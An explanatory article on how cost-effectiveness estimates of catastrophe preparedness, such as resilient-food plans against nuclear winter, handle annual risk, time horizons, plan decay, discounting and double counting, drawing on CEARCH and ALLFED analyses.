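# Time horizons and discounting in cost-effectiveness estimates of catastrophe preparedness

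## What does a cost-effectiveness estimate of preparedness contain?

Catastrophe preparedness means taking measures in advance to reduce the harm a disaster would do. Health ministries stockpile masks and vaccines against a pandemic, researchers test foods that could be produced under a darkened sky, and grid operators plan how to restore electricity after a long blackout. These measures cost money now and reduce harm only if the catastrophe comes while the stock or plan is still usable. Analysts therefore multiply the harm a measure would avert by the probability that the catastrophe comes within that time, and compare the result with the cost. The simplest version of this calculation has five inputs, some of which can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

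### Preparedness and prevention

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines preparedness in its glossary (*Preparedness*, 2017) as the knowledge and capacities that governments, organisations and individuals develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Examples include contingency planning, stockpiles and training exercises. Another entry, *Prevention*, covers measures that avoid the risk altogether, such as embankments against floods.

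For global catastrophes, it helps to define prevention as making the event less likely and preparedness as reducing the harm once it happens. This differs slightly from UNDRR's glossary, which counts earthquake-resistant construction as prevention even though it doesn't make earthquakes less likely. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use "prevention" only for lowering the chance that a catastrophe occurs, "response" for keeping it from reaching a global scale, and "resilience" for keeping a global catastrophe from killing everyone. They add that the boundaries are not sharp and that one activity may help at several stages. In these terms, preparedness is the advance work for response and resilience.

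Prevention and preparedness change different numbers in the estimate. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely lowers the annual risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A food plan for nuclear winter lowers the number of deaths if the catastrophe happens, without changing the annual risk.

Cost-effectiveness estimates usually assume that preparedness doesn't change the annual risk of a catastrophe. In *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares causes that donors might fund, lists two ways this assumption could fail. Countries that expect to survive a nuclear winter might become less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and rival states might see the preparations as a sign of coming war. Either effect would raise the annual risk, and an analyst who holds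 the risk fixed would miss the increase.

### The basic formula

The expected benefit of a preparation is a product of four numbers:

expected harm averted = annual risk × harm if it happens × share of harm averted × period of effectiveness

The period of effectiveness is the number of years during which the preparation would still help if the catastrophe happened. Dividing the cost by the expected harm averted gives a cost per life saved or per year of healthy life gained. Some authors invert this ratio and report the benefit per dollar.

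Suppose a preparation costs $100 million and would save 10 million lives in a catastrophe with an annual risk of 0.5%. The 10 million combines two of the factors, the number of deaths without the preparation and the share it would prevent. It could be 10% of 100 million deaths or 1% of a billion. In one year the preparation saves 0.005 × 10 million = 50,000 expected lives. If it stays effective for 20 years, it saves 1 million expected lives, at $100 each.

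The expected 1 million lives saved is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Most likely, no catastrophe occurs during the 20 years and the preparation saves nobody, but in about one case in ten it saves 10 million people. The simple product slightly overstates the odds when a catastrophe can strike only once. It also applies no discount rate, so a life saved in year 20 counts as much as a life saved tomorrow.

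The formula only multiplies and divides, so a given percentage error has the same effect in any input. Halving the annual risk doubles the cost per life to $200, and so does cutting the period of effectiveness to ten years. The choice of horizon therefore matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe, although most of the debate is usually about the probability.

The share of harm averted involves more hidden assumptions than the other factors do. Estimating it requires comparing the deaths that would occur with the preparation to the deaths that would occur without it, after people had improvised what they could. The estimate also has to allow for the chance that nobody uses the preparation when a catastrophe happens.

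CEARCH's earlier and shorter *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* shows how small the share can become. It evaluates a pilot study for one resilient food, meaning a food that people can produce with little or no sunlight or in a much colder climate, such as seaweed or sugar made from plant fibre. The model lowers its estimate to account for wrecked infrastructure, political obstacles and economic collapse, any of which could stop a country from deploying the food. Most of these deductions are subjective. After them, the model estimates that the pilot study reduces famine deaths by 0.66%, or about 16 million people in a catastrophe of the size that CEARCH models.

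### Lives, DALYs and dollars

An estimate must measure harm in some unit, and the choice of unit determines the type of analysis. A cost-effectiveness analysis measures costs in money and benefits in natural units, such as lives saved or cases prevented, while a cost-benefit analysis measures both in money. LibreTexts' *Types of economic analyses* gives the result of the first as dollars per effect and the result of the second as a benefit–cost ratio or a net present value (benefits minus costs). Textbooks call an analysis with results in dollars per year of healthy life a cost-utility analysis, but work on catastrophes generally calls this cost-effectiveness analysis too.

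The estimate measures health losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. According to WHO's *Global burden of disease*, the measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in less than full health, which puts deaths and illness on one scale. In the CEARCH model of a sunlight catastrophe, each famine death accounts for about 32 DALYs.

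Cost-benefit analysts instead need a dollar value for a life, and they usually use the value of a statistical life. This is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not on what anyone would pay to save a named person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this $14.2 million figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

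At that price, the million expected lives in the example are worth $14.2 trillion, or 142,000 times the cost. There are reasons to distrust such a high ratio. Most victims of a global famine would not be Americans, and people with lower incomes pay less for safety. What people will pay for a tiny reduction in risk is also a poor guide to what a society could spend on a very large reduction. But even at a hundredth of the American value, the benefits are 1,420 times the cost.

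A benefit-cost ratio above 1 means that the preparation is worth its cost, given the monetary value assigned to a life. A figure such as $100 per life saved has to be compared with an alternative before anyone can judge whether the preparation is worth funding. CEARCH compares its results with those of the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends as the most cost-effective.

Here are the inputs of the pilot study next to those of the example:

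| | Example | CEARCH's pilot study |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Harm if it happens | 100 million deaths | 98 billion DALYs |
| Share averted | 10% | 0.66% |
| Period of effectiveness | 20 years | 17 years |
| Cost | $100 million | $23 million |
| Result | $100 per life | about $10 per DALY |

The calculation for the pilot study includes one more factor, 0.87, because a catastrophe might come before the study is finished. The product is about 2.4 million expected DALYs, or 10,000 per $100,000. CEARCH estimates that this is 14 times the cost-effectiveness of a GiveWell top charity.

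### Two spans of time

The estimate uses two time periods that are easy to confuse. The period of effectiveness ends when the stock expires, the officials who knew the plan have left, or better technology replaces the preparation. The evaluation period is the time over which the analyst counts the consequences of a catastrophe, or of averting it. It is not a separate factor in the formula because the harm term already accounts for it.

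Health economists face the same difficulty and have no common vocabulary for it. *Dealing with Time in Health Economic Evaluation* (O'Mahony, Newall and van Rosmalen, 2015) distinguishes the "implementation period", during which people receive an intervention, from the "analytic horizon", over which the analyst assesses costs and effects. *On time horizons in health economic evaluations* (Haacker, Hallett and Atun, 2020) calls them the policy period and the evaluation period.

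The World Health Organization's CHOICE programme, which compares health interventions across diseases, long kept the two visibly apart. As *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* recounts, its analysts used to model ten years of an intervention but count the health effects over the recipients' whole lives. (They now model the intervention over a lifetime as well.)

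For preparedness, the relevant period is the useful life of a plan, not the time taken to deliver it. A ministry may write a plan in one year and be able to use it for twenty.

Suppose that each of the 10 million people in the example would go on to live 30 more healthy years. The preparation then averts 30 million expected DALYs, at about $3.30 each. If an analyst stops counting everything at year 20 because the preparation wears out then, many of those years are left out. A catastrophe could come at any point in the 20 years, so on average only ten years remain in which to count the survivors' lives. This cutoff alone removes two thirds of the estimated benefit and raises the estimated cost to $10 per DALY.

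Official guidance has sometimes encouraged this mistake. According to *Forthcoming change*, a British government notice on transport appraisal, the Treasury's Green Book used to say the appraisal period should cover the assets' useful life. This rule may do little harm for a road, whose benefits mostly end when the road does, but it suits a famine plan badly.

A plan's benefits can outlast the plan by far more than a human lifetime. If a famine would have brought down governments and set back industry for centuries, a plan that works for only 20 years could avert centuries of loss. Health economics has a milder version of this. O'Mahony and colleagues point out that the effects of eradicating a disease may never end, and that estimates become more uncertain the further ahead they reach. CEARCH leaves out the long-term benefits of averting mass famine altogether. An analyst may have good reasons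 not to count effects that far ahead, but they are reasons for a short evaluation period and have no bearing on how long the plan will work. The fact that plans go out of date also doesn't show that the consequences of a catastrophe would be brief.

### Uncertain risks and skewed results

Annual risk is the hardest input to estimate, because probabilities usually come from counting past events, and the worst catastrophes have few or no precedents. About 80 years have passed since the only use of nuclear weapons in war. If the annual risk of a large nuclear war were a constant 0.1%, the chance of going 80 years without one would be 92%. At 1% it would be 45%. The record is only about twice as likely under the lower figure, but using 1% instead of 0.1% cuts the example's estimate from $500 to $50 per life.

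Published estimates span much the same range. *Cost effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) uses a risk of about 0.3% a year for full-scale nuclear war. CEARCH estimates 0.10% for a conflict with at least 100 detonations involving the United States, Russia or China. In a reply to that estimate, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches resilient foods, cited published estimates of up to 1%. Another commenter objected that the 1% refers to the launch of a weapon, which need not lead to 100 detonations.

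The probability of a catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe is defined. In the earlier CEARCH report, the annual risk of a severe loss of sunlight is 0.025%, and nuclear war accounts for over 95% of the threat. The later report includes any event that cools the land by at least 1°C, so its annual risk is ten times as high, about 0.25%, and comes mainly from volcanoes. Both figures can be right, but combining the probability from the broad definition with the death toll from the narrow one would overstate the expected deaths.

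Even the method of averaging can change the result severalfold. CEARCH had three estimates of the chance that nuclear winter follows a large nuclear war: 60%, about 9% and 0.04%. These are too few to show which averaging method is better. CEARCH combined them into 20%, close to their simple average. A commenter proposed the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives low estimates more influence, and got 3.6%. That change alone would cut the pilot study's estimated cost-effectiveness from 14 times the GiveWell benchmark to 2.5 times. The report's author replied that a probability of a few per cent would be unjustifiably confident when experts disagree so widely and only three estimates exist, two of them made in-house.

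Analysts often handle such doubts with a Monte Carlo model. They replace each single input with a range of values and a probability for each value. A computer draws one value for every input, runs the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The answers show how far the result could plausibly lie from the central estimate. But the simulation adds no new evidence, and if the ranges are guesses, the spread of answers is also a guess.

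CEARCH ran 3,000 draws for the pilot study, using mostly subjective ranges. The mean stayed at 14 times the benchmark, but the pilot study did worse than the benchmark in 53% of the draws, so the median was below the benchmark. Only 18% reached at least ten times the benchmark.

A gap this large between mean and median is normal when a model multiplies uncertain inputs. For example, the best guess for an input might be 1, with the true value as likely to be ten times larger as ten times smaller. The values 0.1, 1 and 10 have a median of 1 but a mean of 3.7, because 10 is much further above 1 than 0.1 is below it. Many of these models use a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a multiplicative scale. Its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread of the logarithm. If 95% of the probability lies within a factor of ten either side of the median, the mean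 is twice the median. When three independent inputs of that kind are multiplied, the mean of the product is eight times its median, and with four inputs it is sixteen times.

A donor who wants to avert as many DALYs as possible in expectation should go by the mean and fund the pilot study. A donor who would fund it only if it were more likely than not to beat the GiveWell charities should give to those charities instead. The mean is the usual choice for spending on rare disasters because most of the time the disaster does not happen, so almost any preparation is worthless by the median. But the mean depends on the few draws in which everything turns out favourably, which are the hardest to check. CEARCH itself expects its figure to fall with further research, because the causes that look best in a first comparison do so partly because of errors in their favour.

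## Why do published estimates stop after a few decades?

Most published estimates assume that a preparation stays useful for 10 to 25 years. The papers usually defend this number in a sentence or two, although it multiplies the result just as directly as the annual risk does. Some of their reasons concern how plans, equipment and institutions age, and evidence could test those. Other reasons reflect a wish not to overstate the benefit, but choosing a cautious lifetime helps only if the rest of the estimate is equally cautious.

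### The horizons that analysts chose

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, estimated what planning and research on resilient foods would be worth before a nuclear winter or a smaller harvest failure. They took one of their horizons from an estimate that two of them had published in 2016. That earlier estimate dealt with events that cut world harvests by about 10%, such as a very large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war, or extreme weather on several continents at once. The two researchers put the annual risk of such an event at 0.3% to 3% and the deaths at 20 million to 2 billion, with a median of 400 million. They then set ranges, largely by judgement, for how far four successive steps would raise the chance of feeding everyone with resilient foods. Each range covers 95% of the probability:

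| Step | Added cost | Chance of feeding everyone | Years of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | none | 0.1–1% | – |
| Plan | $1–30 million | 1–10% | 3–30 |
| Research | $10–100 million | 3–30% | 6–60 |
| Development outside the laboratory | $10–100 million | 7–70% | 6–60 |
| Training | $10–100 billion | 9–90% | 10 |

The low estimate of how long a plan lasts is about one presidential term, and the high estimate is for a plan that somebody has maintained. The researchers doubled these estimates for research because it generally lasts longer than planning. They calculated the total lives saved by multiplying the expected lives saved in the first year by the number of years. They didn't discount future lives because analysts typically don't, and because a growing population would leave more lives to save later.

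With round central values of a 1% annual risk, 400 million deaths, and a three-percentage-point increase in the chance of feeding everyone, a plan saves 120,000 expected lives a year. Over 9.5 years, the median of the plan's range, it saves 1.1 million. If the plan costs $5.5 million, that is about $5 per expected life saved. The full simulation, with 32,000 draws, gave costs from less than $1 to $400 per expected life saved for plans, research and development. For training, which costs about a thousand times as much, the median was $6,000.

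Part of that wide range arises because the researchers sampled a plan's cost and lifetime independently, although a long-lived plan is more expensive because it needs continual briefing and updating. Some samples pair 30 years of effectiveness with a $1 million budget, or $0.28 per life at the round values above, and others pair three years with $30 million, or $83 per life. If the three-year plan had the $1 million budget and the 30-year plan had the $30 million budget, the figures would be about $3 and $8. The researchers knowingly chose independence because it makes the unfavourable end of the range look worse, but it also makes the favourable end look better.

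For the 2022 paper, David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, kept roughly the same horizon of 5 to 50 years (5th and 95th percentiles), with a mean of 20. His co-author Anders Sandberg, who supplied an alternative set of inputs, chose 30 to 150 years, with a mean of about 75. Sandberg based his figure on how often industry replaces or refurbishes its plants, because some resilient foods would come from converted factories and a conversion plan stays useful as long as factories of that type exist.

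In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues had already made a similar estimate for a solar storm, electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack that stopped industry. Their package includes ten large shortwave radio stations, 4,000 receivers with their own power supply, tested instructions for making stoves, hand tools and animal-drawn vehicles, and government plans for moving people to food and water. In the model built mainly on Denkenberger's inputs, the package works for 10 to 50 years, with a mean of 25. Sandberg chose 5 to 50 years, with a mean of 20, because he was conservative about how long the radios would last. His horizon was by far the longer one in the food estimate, and he based both of his horizons on how long a particular kind of equipment would last.

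### How far the horizon moves the result

Both models in the food paper measure harm as a share of the value of humanity's long-term future. One combines Denkenberger's inputs with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's inputs throughout. For a full-scale nuclear war, the average inputs and their products are:

| | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
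| Annual risk | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of future value lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 30% | 20% |
| Mean period of effectiveness | 20 years | 75 years |
| Future value preserved, own horizon | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| The same with 20 years | 1.5% | 0.14% |
| The same with 75 years | 5.7% | 0.5% |

The two models' results differ by a factor of three when each uses its own horizon, but by a factor of eleven when both use the same one. Sandberg thinks a nuclear war would do far less damage to the long-term future than the other author does, but his longer horizon offsets most of that difference. The final results alone therefore make the two authors seem to agree much more closely than they do.

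Multiplying averages is a shortcut that gives a result close to the full simulation's. With this method, one year of preparation against nuclear war preserves 0.007% of future value in Sandberg's model. Denkenberger and colleagues report 0.008% for having the preparation ready a year sooner, a figure that also includes smaller harvest failures.

The time horizon is seldom the largest source of uncertainty within a single estimate. In the 2016 estimate, a plan's lifetime and the annual risk each span a factor of ten, while the number of deaths spans a factor of a hundred. On a logarithmic scale, the lifetime contributes only about a tenth of the variance in the cost per life. But readers can see the hundredfold range of deaths and treat the result with suitable caution, whereas choosing a mean lifetime of 75 years instead of 20 shifts the whole range of results, and readers can't detect that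 shift from the range's width.

### A benefit that fades

The benefit of a preparation usually fades gradually rather than ending on a certain date. CEARCH gives the persistence of its pilot study as 17 "equivalent baseline years", meaning that the total benefit equals 17 years at its initial strength. A benefit that shrank by about 6% a year indefinitely would have the same total, with more than a third of it remaining in year 17 and about 5% in year 50. An estimate with a short persistence figure may therefore still include benefits from later years.

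At its initial strength, the pilot study would avert about 162,000 expected DALYs a year. Seventeen years at that rate, multiplied by 0.87 to account for the delay before the study is finished, gives the published estimate of 2.4 million DALYs.

With everything else unchanged, a persistence of three years would lower the result from 14 to 2.5 times the GiveWell benchmark, and Sandberg's 75 years would raise it to 62 times. By coincidence, the disputed change in how CEARCH averaged its probabilities of nuclear winter has the same effect as a persistence of three years.

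The factor of 0.87 makes most sense if the study's benefit ends on a fixed date, for example because other researchers would have done the work by then. A delay of a little over two years would then remove 13% of the 17 years of benefit. If the study instead stayed useful for 17 years from its completion, the delay would shift that period without shortening it, and the loss would be negligible because the annual risk is so low.

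### What wears out and what money can renew

Staff turnover is a good reason to assume that government plans stay useful for only a short time. In the electricity study, Denkenberger and colleagues expect the officials who know the plan to leave, and they suggest spending some of the budget on teaching their successors. Other parts of the package last longer. Shortwave radios have few moving parts and work for decades, and they wear less if they stay unplugged, as they must to survive an electromagnetic pulse. Instructions for making hand tools and harnessing animals hardly go out of date, because the tools aren't changing.

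One average for the whole package leaves out how its parts depend on each other. Suppose a food plan needs both factories that workers can convert and officials who remember how to organise the conversion. If each disappears at a constant rate, the two rates add:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

If the factories have a mean life of 75 years and the officials' knowledge has a mean life of 20, the plan has a mean life of about 16 years. Sandberg's horizon is therefore too long if success depends on people who know the plan. If written instructions would be enough, the plan no longer depends on the officials' knowledge, and a mean life of 75 years becomes plausible. Neither author measured how long past emergency plans stayed usable. Records of such plans, and of exercises held years after officials wrote the plans, would be better evidence than the length of a presidential term.

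Maintenance can also keep a plan working for longer. Denkenberger and colleagues would spend most of about $100 million on resilient foods within a few years, then a smaller amount to maintain preparedness. The $100 million preparation in the earlier example saves 50,000 expected lives a year for 20 years, at $100 per life. If $2 million a year kept it working after that, each additional life saved would cost $40. At $5 million a year, the cost would be $100 per life, the same as in the first 20 years.

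How fast a preparation decays without upkeep depends on the preparation, but when it becomes useless depends partly on whether someone pays to maintain it. An estimate that ends when an unmaintained plan fails leaves out the option of renewing it cheaply. The opposite mistake is to count 75 years of benefits but leave out the cost of renewing the plan.

### Progress that makes a plan obsolete or less necessary

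New technology can make a plan unusable, as when the factories it relies on have closed. That shortens the period of effectiveness. Technology and growth can also make the catastrophe itself less deadly, which lowers the harm in later years and leaves the plan as usable as before. An analyst who has already let the harm fall each year shouldn't shorten the horizon again for the same reason. (The arrival of transformative AI could do either, and Denkenberger and colleagues give it as one reason for counting fewer years for food than for AI safety.)

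A commenter on *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, an interim version of the food model, asked whether it allowed for a century of gains in farm productivity. The commenter said experts expected yields to rise by 50% by 2050. The objection is reasonable for slow warming, the case the commenter had in mind, because farmers would have decades to adapt, but it is weaker for a sudden loss of sunlight. Better seed does little for crops that get no warmth, and the world stores only about half a year of food.

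CEARCH built a trend of this kind into its 2024 report on nuclear and volcanic winter. The report evaluates a $1 million campaign in which two people would spend five years persuading governments to prepare for a global food shortage. CEARCH expects the campaign to avert 6,000 deaths on average and 24,000 DALYs per $100,000, about 30 times the GiveWell benchmark. According to a reviewer of the model, the benefit persists for the equivalent of 25 years, and food insecurity falls by 1.76% a year from 2024 to 2100. That rate is the geometric mean of four past trends:

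| Indicator | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|
| Disease burden of nutritional deficiencies, 1990–2019 | 3.24% |
| Extreme poverty, 1961–2018 | 2.67% |
| Undernourishment, 2000–2022 | 1.45% |
| Cereal production per person, 1961–2022 | 0.76% |

A decline of 1.76% a year affects the sum as a discount rate would, but later deaths still count fully, and there are fewer of them to avert in the model. The decline alone would leave the equivalent of about 42 full years between 2024 and 2100, so other deductions must account for the rest of the reduction to 25.

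The reviewer wanted a faster decline. Using only extreme poverty and two measures of the disease burden from malnutrition gives a decline of 2.88% a year and cuts the persistence to 18.4 years, which lowers the campaign's value by 26%. The argument for tracking poverty is that poor people starve when prices rise. In low-income countries in 2017, a diet with enough calories cost $0.86 a day. If food prices tripled, it would cost $2.58, more than the daily income of someone at the extreme poverty line ($2.15). Someone earning $160 a day would still spend less than 2% of it on the same diet.

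The report's author replied that a world without extreme poverty could still suffer a famine. In the CEARCH model of mild cooling, all the deaths come from the 20% of cases in which countries stop trading food, and the author suspects that development makes countries more dependent on trade. If that is right, falling poverty is a poor guide to how many people would die, and the decline should be slower than 1.76%, or even absent. The reviewer's argument applies better to a crisis in which trade continues at very high prices. The right trend to extrapolate therefore depends on how people would die, which a longer record of past poverty would not show.

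### Work that others would have done later

A donor who pays for a pilot study can claim credit only for the years until someone else would have paid for it. If a government would have run the same study in ten years, the donor has brought it forward by ten years, however long the findings remain valid. Assuming a constant yearly chance makes this effect easy to include in an estimate. If others have a 5% chance each year of doing the work, the donor can expect credit for 20 years. If the findings also go stale at 5% a year, the credit falls to about ten years.

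No one has good data on that chance for resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues argue that novel-food companies and disaster-planning agencies are not focusing on global catastrophes. They write that without new funding, some of the work might not happen or might come much later. CEARCH finds that governments do very little to prepare for a large global food shortage.

Advocates commonly cite this neglect to argue that the first dollars spent on the work are unusually valuable. The same neglect favours a long horizon, so they can't consistently shorten the horizon on the grounds that others will soon step in. Critics who expect governments to prepare before long should be able to say what would prompt them. The most likely prompt is probably a frightening but limited event, such as an eruption that ruins one harvest, and the horizon would then depend on how often such events occur.

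### Uncertain forecasts

Nobody can confidently forecast the risk of nuclear war in 2080, but leaving out every year after 2050 gives the same total as assuming that the risk will be zero from then on. An analyst who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% can use the average, 0.55%. Uncertainty about the risk widens the range around the result, but it lowers the central estimate only if there is some reason to expect the risk to fall.

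Some of the relevant risks are also fairly predictable. CEARCH attributes most of the risk of a cooling catastrophe to volcanoes, which aren't affected by politics. A commenter on the pilot-study estimate pointed out that ice cores now give well-constrained intervals between large eruptions. For extreme weather, the expected increase in risk is a reason not to cut estimates off. Denkenberger and colleagues cite a British government study that estimated the chance of simultaneous harvest failures on several continents at about 1% a year and projected that it would rise through the century. They also show that longer projections are possible by extending their nuclear risk estimates for 49 years in one model and 149 in the other, with the risk falling as years pass without a war.

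A plan fits a catastrophe less well the later the catastrophe comes. One written for today's arsenals, crops and trade routes may be poorly suited to those of 2080. But this is another way that plans go out of date, and the period of effectiveness already accounts for it.

### Caution in one input and optimism in another

A short horizon is often just a safety margin, as with Sandberg's figure for the radios. Denkenberger and colleagues also acknowledge that counting a longer period for AI safety than for food probably biases the comparison against food. A plan that beats its benchmark with ten years of benefits will also beat it with thirty, so a short horizon can support a decision to fund. But a plan that falls short at ten years may succeed at thirty, so an analyst who wants to reject a preparation has to use a realistic or generous horizon.

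The margin also disappears if another input is too favourable. Shortening the horizon from 75 years to 20 divides the benefit by 3.75, and putting the share of harm averted at 30% when it is really 8% multiplies the benefit by the same amount. The 30% in the survey model comes from a questionnaire that ALLFED sent to 32 researchers. Eight replied, of whom two were authors of the paper and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that the wording presupposed that preparation would do some good, and that such biases would make resilient foods look more cost-effective. CEARCH estimated a reduction of only 0.66% for a single food at about a quarter of the cost. The two percentages measure different harms, but they differ by a far larger factor than any plausible horizons do.

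The annual risk can have the same effect. The interim food model allowed for a risk of full-scale nuclear war as high as 7% a year. The commenter who asked about farm yields objected that this would mean a war about every 14 years, which is hard to reconcile with 75 years without one. The corresponding upper figure in the 2022 paper is 2%.

The doubtful input in the 2024 report is the campaign's chance of success. CEARCH relied mainly on seven experts, whose estimates averaged 24%, and the reviewer warned that experts tend to overrate work in their own field. The report's author agreed that this was likely, but noted that only two of the seven worked on food resilience, and those two averaged 30%. If the true chance were 12%, the campaign would be worth half as much, the same loss as cutting its persistence from 25 years to 12.5.

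## How does the chance that no catastrophe happens enter the sum?

Most preparations for rare catastrophes expire before anyone needs them. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the chance that 20 years pass without the catastrophe is 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%. An estimate should count this chance exactly once. An analyst who counts it twice makes a good plan look nearly worthless, and one who multiplies the annual risk by too many years can get a probability above 100%. Each year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that the annual risk was lower than people feared, which affects the estimate too.

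### Counting the quiet outcome once

The $100 million preparation in the earlier example saves about 1 million expected lives over 20 years, an average that already includes the chance of no catastrophe by counting those outcomes as zero lives saved. Multiplying by the 10% chance of catastrophe again would count that chance twice, reducing the estimate to 100,000 expected lives and raising the cost to $1,000 per life. The second multiplication would be correct only if two independent events, each with a 10% chance, both had to happen before the preparation saved anyone.

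The same mistake is harder to notice when it occurs in another input. If an analyst asks experts how likely a food plan is to save lives, some will give a low number because they think a nuclear winter is unlikely. When the analyst multiplies their answer by the annual risk, the low probability of a nuclear winter is counted twice. The analyst can avoid this by asking the experts to assume that the catastrophe has happened. The questionnaire behind the survey model did this. According to Denkenberger and colleagues, it asked by what percentage $100 million of preparation would reduce the harm from a full-scale nuclear war.

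The opposite error is to count benefits from years after a plan has stopped working. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 95% after about 600 years, but a plan that lapses after 20 years can reduce the risk only during those 20. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period among the errors that inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

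### When only the first catastrophe counts

Multiplying the annual risk p by the number of years T treats every year alike. If only the first catastrophe matters, later years count for less, because an earlier catastrophe may already have happened. For the first one to come in year t, the world must get through t − 1 quiet years and then have a catastrophe, so year t has the weight

p × (1 − p)^(t−1)

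At 0.5% a year, the weight is 0.50% in the first year, 0.45% in the 20th and 0.30% in the 100th. There is no need to add the weights one by one. The catastrophe either comes at some point in the T years or doesn't come at all, and the chance that it doesn't is (1 − p)^T. The total is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

Here is how the two methods compare at 0.5% a year:

| Years | p × T | Chance of at least one | Overstatement |
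|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4.9% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 50 | 25% | 22% | 13% |
| 75 | 37.5% | 31% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 39% | 27% |
| 200 | 100% | 63% | 58% |

When p × T is well below 1, the relative overstatement is about half of p × T. A product of 10% is therefore about 5% too high in relative terms, whether it comes from 20 years at 0.5% a year or from 100 years at 0.1%.

Over 10 to 25 years, the usual range in published estimates, the shortcut makes little difference. It changes the cost in the example from $105 to $100 per life, which is far smaller than the uncertainty from any other input. Over Sandberg's 75 years it is off by a fifth, and over a century or more an analyst should use the exact formula.

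Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years can become inaccurate sooner when both are high. In the 2016 estimate for smaller harvest failures, the annual risk could be as high as 3% and research could stay useful for up to 60 years. Multiplying these two figures gives 1.8, but the chance of at least one failure over 60 years is 84%.

Still, 1.8 is the expected number of harvest failures, and the product is the right multiplier if failures can recur and the same plan helps each time. In the survey model, the risk of a 10% shortfall averages 3% a year. Over 20 years that makes 0.6 expected shortfalls, but only a 46% chance of at least one. A plan for rationing and trade can work repeatedly, and officials may run it better the second time, but a stockpile of masks works only once unless someone refills it.

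It is less clear whether a second full-scale nuclear war would follow a first. A first war would be a reason to think that such wars are more likely than people had assumed. But Denkenberger and colleagues point out that it might use up or destroy most of the warheads, or damage civilisation too badly for anyone to fight another on that scale. Counting only the first war is the cautious choice. It also fits the preparation, because a plan that relies on today's factories and trade routes would probably not survive its first use intact.

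### Adding the rates at which a plan can end

The formulas so far assume that the preparation works fully until a fixed date and then stops. A more realistic version gives it a constant chance of lapsing each year. The calculation is easier in continuous time, where p and the lapse rate w are yearly rates.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use this approach for false alarms in missile warning systems. They assume that alarms arrive at random at a constant rate x, so the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−xt). At a rate of 0.5% a year over 20 years, this gives 9.5%, the same as the yearly formula.

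For a preparation to be of use at time t, three things must be true:

- no catastrophe has come before t, which has the probability e^(−pt)
- the preparation has not lapsed before t, which has the probability e^(−wt)
- the catastrophe comes in the short interval dt after t, which has the probability p dt

Multiplying these and adding up over all future times gives the chance that anyone ever uses the preparation:

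∫₀^∞ p e^(−(p+w)t) dt = p / (p + w)

The chance that the catastrophe happens before the plan lapses is the catastrophe rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or p/(p + w). With p = 0.5% and w = 5%, this is 0.5/5.5, or 9.1%. A lapse rate of 5% means an average life of 20 years, and the chance for a plan that lasts exactly 20 years is similar, at 9.5%. For an average life of 75 years, the chance is 27%, compared with 31% for a plan that lasts exactly 75 years.

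Anything else that can end the benefit adds its own rate to the denominator. Barrett and colleagues likewise add the rates of different kinds of false alarm, because any one of them is enough. If there is also a 5% chance each year that somebody else does the work, the donor's preparation has a 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%, chance of making a difference. A yearly chance that transformative AI arrives and makes the plan irrelevant is added in the same way. So is a discount rate, although the result is then a present value rather than a probability.

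Because p is usually much smaller than the other rates, halving it roughly halves the result. The largest rate in the denominator affects the result most, so removing a small one makes little difference. If a plan lapses at 20% a year because officials leave, a donor gains almost nothing by improving equipment that fails at 1% a year.

An analyst might also double count by assuming that a plan loses 5% of its value each year and then ignoring all benefits after 20 years because plans last about 20 years. In this formula, the cutoff lowers the chance of use from 9.1% to 6.1%, which removes a third of the benefit for a reason that the 5% rate already covers. A cutoff is appropriate only if it represents something else, such as a date on which a treaty will close the factories that the plan needs.

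The rates can be added like this only if they are constant and independent. Governments may refresh their plans when tension rises, which would make the plans more likely to be ready when a war comes than the formula suggests. The formula is too optimistic if officials let preparations lapse during a long calm and a crisis then breaks out within weeks.

### Quiet years as evidence

The annual risk is uncertain, and past years without a catastrophe are evidence about it. Consider again the analyst who thinks that 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, for an average of 0.55%. Eighty years without a catastrophe are about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher, so after them the analyst should give the lower figure a probability of about two thirds. The average then falls to 0.39% because the analyst has learned more about which figure is right, not because the risk has changed.

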